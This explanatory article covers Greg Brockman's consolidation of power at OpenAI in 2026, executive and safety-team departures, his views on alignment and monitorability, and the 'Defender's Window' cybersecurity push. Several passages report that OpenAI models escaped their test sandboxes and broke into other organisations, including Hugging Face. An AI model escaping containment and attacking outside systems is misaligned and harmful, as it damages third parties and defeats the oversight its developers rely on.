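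Simo also told staff in the memo that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, would share business and operations. Dresser took over most of the duties of Brad Lightcap, who left his post as chief operating officer to work on special projects under Altman. Brockman was then one of four executives covering for absent or reassigned colleagues, and his assignment was temporary.

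On Friday 15 May, OpenAI officially put Brockman in charge of product strategy in addition to his work on AI infrastructure, according to a Wired report by Maxwell Zeff quoted in Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI told Wired that it still expected Simo to return and that she had worked with Brockman on the reorganisation. It is hard to see what job she would have returned to, since he now officially held her main responsibility. Daring Fireball had already guessed in April that she might never return.

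OpenAI began to merge ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and its service for outside developers into a single platform for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts Greg Brockman in Charge of Product* lists four groups under Brockman in the new structure, each led by a deputy. Thibault Sottiaux took the core product and platform, Nick Turley took enterprise customers, Ashley Alexander took consumers, and Vijaye Raji took infrastructure, advertising, data science and growth.

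Explaining the merger to Stratechery, Brockman said OpenAI had been treating consumers and businesses as two markets, and he wanted one system that people would use both at home and at work. He accepted that there was some truth in the criticism that the company had been late to agents. Concentrating on one system meant cancelling other things, and he gave the video generator Sora as a painful example. Simo had already told staff in March not to be "distracted by side quests", so the policy did not start with Brockman.

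Simo did not resume her job. OpenAI announced her departure in July, though she stayed on as an adviser. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) reported that Brockman would oversee the ChatGPT business. By 13 July, 智东西 had counted at least 11 senior executives and project leaders who had left OpenAI since April.

### Dresser's dismissal and Altman's remaining duties

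In August Brockman phoned Dresser to tell her that her time at OpenAI was coming to an end, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*, published in November. She had been in the job for eight months. In the company's blog post on the change, he wrote that she had led the revenue organisation "through a formative period for the business". Her successor was Dali Rajic, previously president and chief operating officer of Wiz, Google's cybersecurity company. Lightcap announced the same week that he was leaving too.

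The phone call doesn't fully fit the usual account of how Brockman gained power. The Verge's Hayden Field argued in *OpenAI's executive exodus has one big winner* that he had no "master plan" and filled a vacuum left by other people's exits. This fairly describes April and July, when Simo fell ill and then left, but Brockman created the August vacancy himself. Field said he then took over some of the operating duties that had passed from Lightcap to Dresser.

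In late August, The Verge's *It's Greg Brockman's OpenAI now* described him as having "quietly amassed power" during a year of lawsuits and resignations. Sottiaux told TechCrunch that he likes to say everyone reports to Greg in the end. This isn't literally true. Field said that Brockman controlled all four "arms" of the company, but the areas she listed were scaling and the product groups created in May, and did not include research, finance or policy.

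Altman remained chief executive and, according to Field, concentrated on the company's general direction, long-term research and planned stock-market listing. OpenAI had filed confidentially for the listing in June, and Parekh (2026), in the newsletter article *AI*, gave 2027 as the target. Research stayed with Altman and the research leaders, although they depended on computing power from Brockman's teams. Friar kept the finance post, but 智东西 reported in July that her influence on major financial decisions had shrunk and that colleagues had left her out of some key meetings.

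When Brockman returned in 2024, reporters wondered whether he and Altman could work side by side. They did so by dividing the work. Field thought Altman was happy to hand operations to Brockman, whom he trusted because Brockman had resigned over Altman's firing. She could imagine Brockman as chief executive within two years, with Altman as chairman, if the listing went badly. As evidence of Brockman's ambition, she cited diary entries, made public in Musk's lawsuit, about needing to be in charge. This is speculation, and it may never happen, since she also expected Altman to resist giving up the title.

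### An overdue clear-out or too much in one person's hands

A source told Axios that Brockman was "a founder in founder mode", Silicon Valley's phrase for a founder who deals directly with people throughout a company instead of relying on its managers. He was meeting more customers and teams than ever, and hoped that a new leadership team would help OpenAI overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. Another source saw the departures as an overdue removal of executives who had performed poorly. Both sources were anonymous, and people who kept their jobs would have a reason to approve of the departures.

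Brockman told Stratechery that the right team for one phase of a company is sometimes wrong for the next, and that he had spent much of 2026 building a new team. On CNBC, he pointed out that he and Altman had stayed while other leaders came and went.

The clear-out explanation fits Dresser, whom Brockman dismissed, but it fits other departures badly. Simo and Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, gave up their jobs for health reasons. Malone, the data-centre head, left in August after OpenAI put the infrastructure team under a vice-president, Sachin Katti, which meant Malone no longer reported directly to Brockman. Sizov found it unsurprising that a senior manager would leave after being moved down the hierarchy, and a manager who leaves for that reason need not have been doing poor work.

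Field doubted that the company was as resilient as Brockman claimed, and thought he had to say it was. She also thought that repeated reorganisation hurt productivity even when the new structure made sense, and she expected conflict among the businesses he now ran. Consumer products, enterprise software, health and personal finance handle data in very different ways, and all of them need OpenAI's limited money and computing power.

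Computing power is the hardest of these problems for Brockman. Researchers and product teams both want more than is available. He is responsible for both the supply and the products, so researchers who lose out to ChatGPT would have to appeal to Altman. But he can settle disputes between product teams quickly, which was harder when several executives of similar rank shared the work.

Founder mode also sounds a lot like Brockman's habit before his sabbatical of joining projects without being asked, which annoyed colleagues. In 2026, however, most of the managers concerned worked for him, so he had the right to join their projects and fewer people could tell him to stop.

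Staff could still resist him on some matters. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that in the autumn Brockman withdrew promised donations to a political group that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the pressure from employees, drawing on internal messages.

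The loss of safety and ethics leaders is a more serious concern. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced in July that he was leaving, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist and former leader of a team on OpenAI's mission, announced his exit the same week. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July. In August the Financial Times reported that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year. Axios at one point places Heidecke's and Achiam's exits in the same August week as Dresser's, but both announced their departures in July.

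None of these reports blames Brockman, and many safety staff had also left in 2024, when he didn't run a department. But the later departures came at a bad time. The teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of what Axios, citing Wired, called a "messy reorganization", and OpenAI had just discovered that some of those models had escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations.

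### Brockman on alignment

Brockman answered questions about safety in the Stratechery interview, which came out the day after OpenAI announced Astra. He called Astra the company's "most aligned model yet" and said a lot of computing power had gone into safety and alignment. He thought most people's definition of AGI would fit Astra, the model before it or the one after it.

Brockman thinks OpenAI should treat capability, safety, security and alignment as requirements, each with its own standards, and advance them together. He said safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". If so, OpenAI will sometimes have to delay a model that is otherwise ready. He did not describe the standards or say what result would lead the company to delay a model. The only specific priority he named was monitorability, the ability to observe a model's reasoning and actions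 well enough to catch misbehaviour.

He also said that people must keep control of AI permanently and remain accountable for what it does. He does not think this requires them to inspect everything. His example was the Jalapeño chip. With about a month left before a deadline, an OpenAI model had improved part of the design in ways that the engineers knew to be correct but had not studied. Instead of spending the month working out what it had done, they let it look for further improvements. When they read the changes afterwards, they found several from their own list that they would never have had time to make.

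Brockman considered this acceptable because the engineers had written the design in a form they could verify. OpenAI had also spent much of the year writing detailed instructions for its models on how to do particular jobs. Some of these now made Astra perform worse, but Brockman was similarly relaxed about that and compared the instructions to training wheels.

The interviewer asked whether AI systems that work best with few rules must eventually become uncontrollable. Brockman replied that OpenAI was raising its standards, moving step by step and making progress on monitorability, which states the company's intent more than it answers the question. The chip example doesn't help him much either, because engineers can check whether a circuit gives the right output, but nobody has an equally reliable way to check how a general-purpose agent will behave in situations its developers did not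 foresee.

### The Defender's Window

Brockman's main idea on security is what OpenAI calls the Defender's Window, the period in which leading AI companies have models that are very good at finding security flaws and most attackers do not. Defenders should get access to the models first and use the time to repair their systems. He expects them to be slow, because an attacker can pick up a tool and use it, while a defender has to persuade executives and colleagues. He therefore wants companies to respond as if an attack were already under way.

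He said OpenAI had done this itself, moving 25% of its production engineers to securing its systems and using Astra to look for weaknesses in them. Astra examined the systems' code and how they behaved when running, then helped fix the weaknesses it found.

The interviewer asked why OpenAI had not started sooner. In July its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brockman pointed out that the test had run in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. OpenAI had also announced a programme in February to give trusted defenders access to its models, and early in the year it had assigned some of its best engineers to build a more secure sandbox from scratch. He did not say whether the July test used the new sandbox.

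He conceded that a couple of months earlier "could have also been the time", but argued that weaker models would have achieved much less. This argument is reasonable for security work in general but weak for the sandbox, because the models that escaped in July were evidently able to find the hole. OpenAI could have had them search for it under supervision before relying on the sandbox to contain them.

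### Cybersecurity as a business

The Defender's Window also gives customers a reason to buy from OpenAI quickly. On 3 September the company invited 300 security leaders to its headquarters, and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday*, expected Brockman to announce wider access to its tools for critical infrastructure. In a November interview, he and Friar said cybersecurity would be a bigger opportunity for the company than coding, according to *OpenAI总裁：网络安全业务的规模可能超过编程业务* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇. People who had spoken to him described him as very enthusiastic about the field. The choice of Rajic to run sales suggests that Brockman was already thinking about cybersecurity as a business in August.

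It is far from certain that the business will grow that large. That month, The Information published a newsletter headlined *OpenAI’s Roadmap To Making Cyber Bigger Than Coding Remains Blurry*.

In its November article about Brockman, The Information also linked his push into cybersecurity to a coming "showdown over AI safety". Cybersecurity and AI safety are hard to separate because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Each time OpenAI widens access to such a model, it gains customers but also takes on some risk of misuse.

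Brockman has leaned towards wider access to these models. He told Stratechery that the instinct to restrict them tightly had slowed defenders down, and that it would be wrong for a few laboratories to keep such capabilities to themselves forever. Someone more worried about misuse would accept a longer delay in exchange for better safeguards. Heidecke would have been an obvious person to make that case at OpenAI, but he had left before the sales effort began in earnest.
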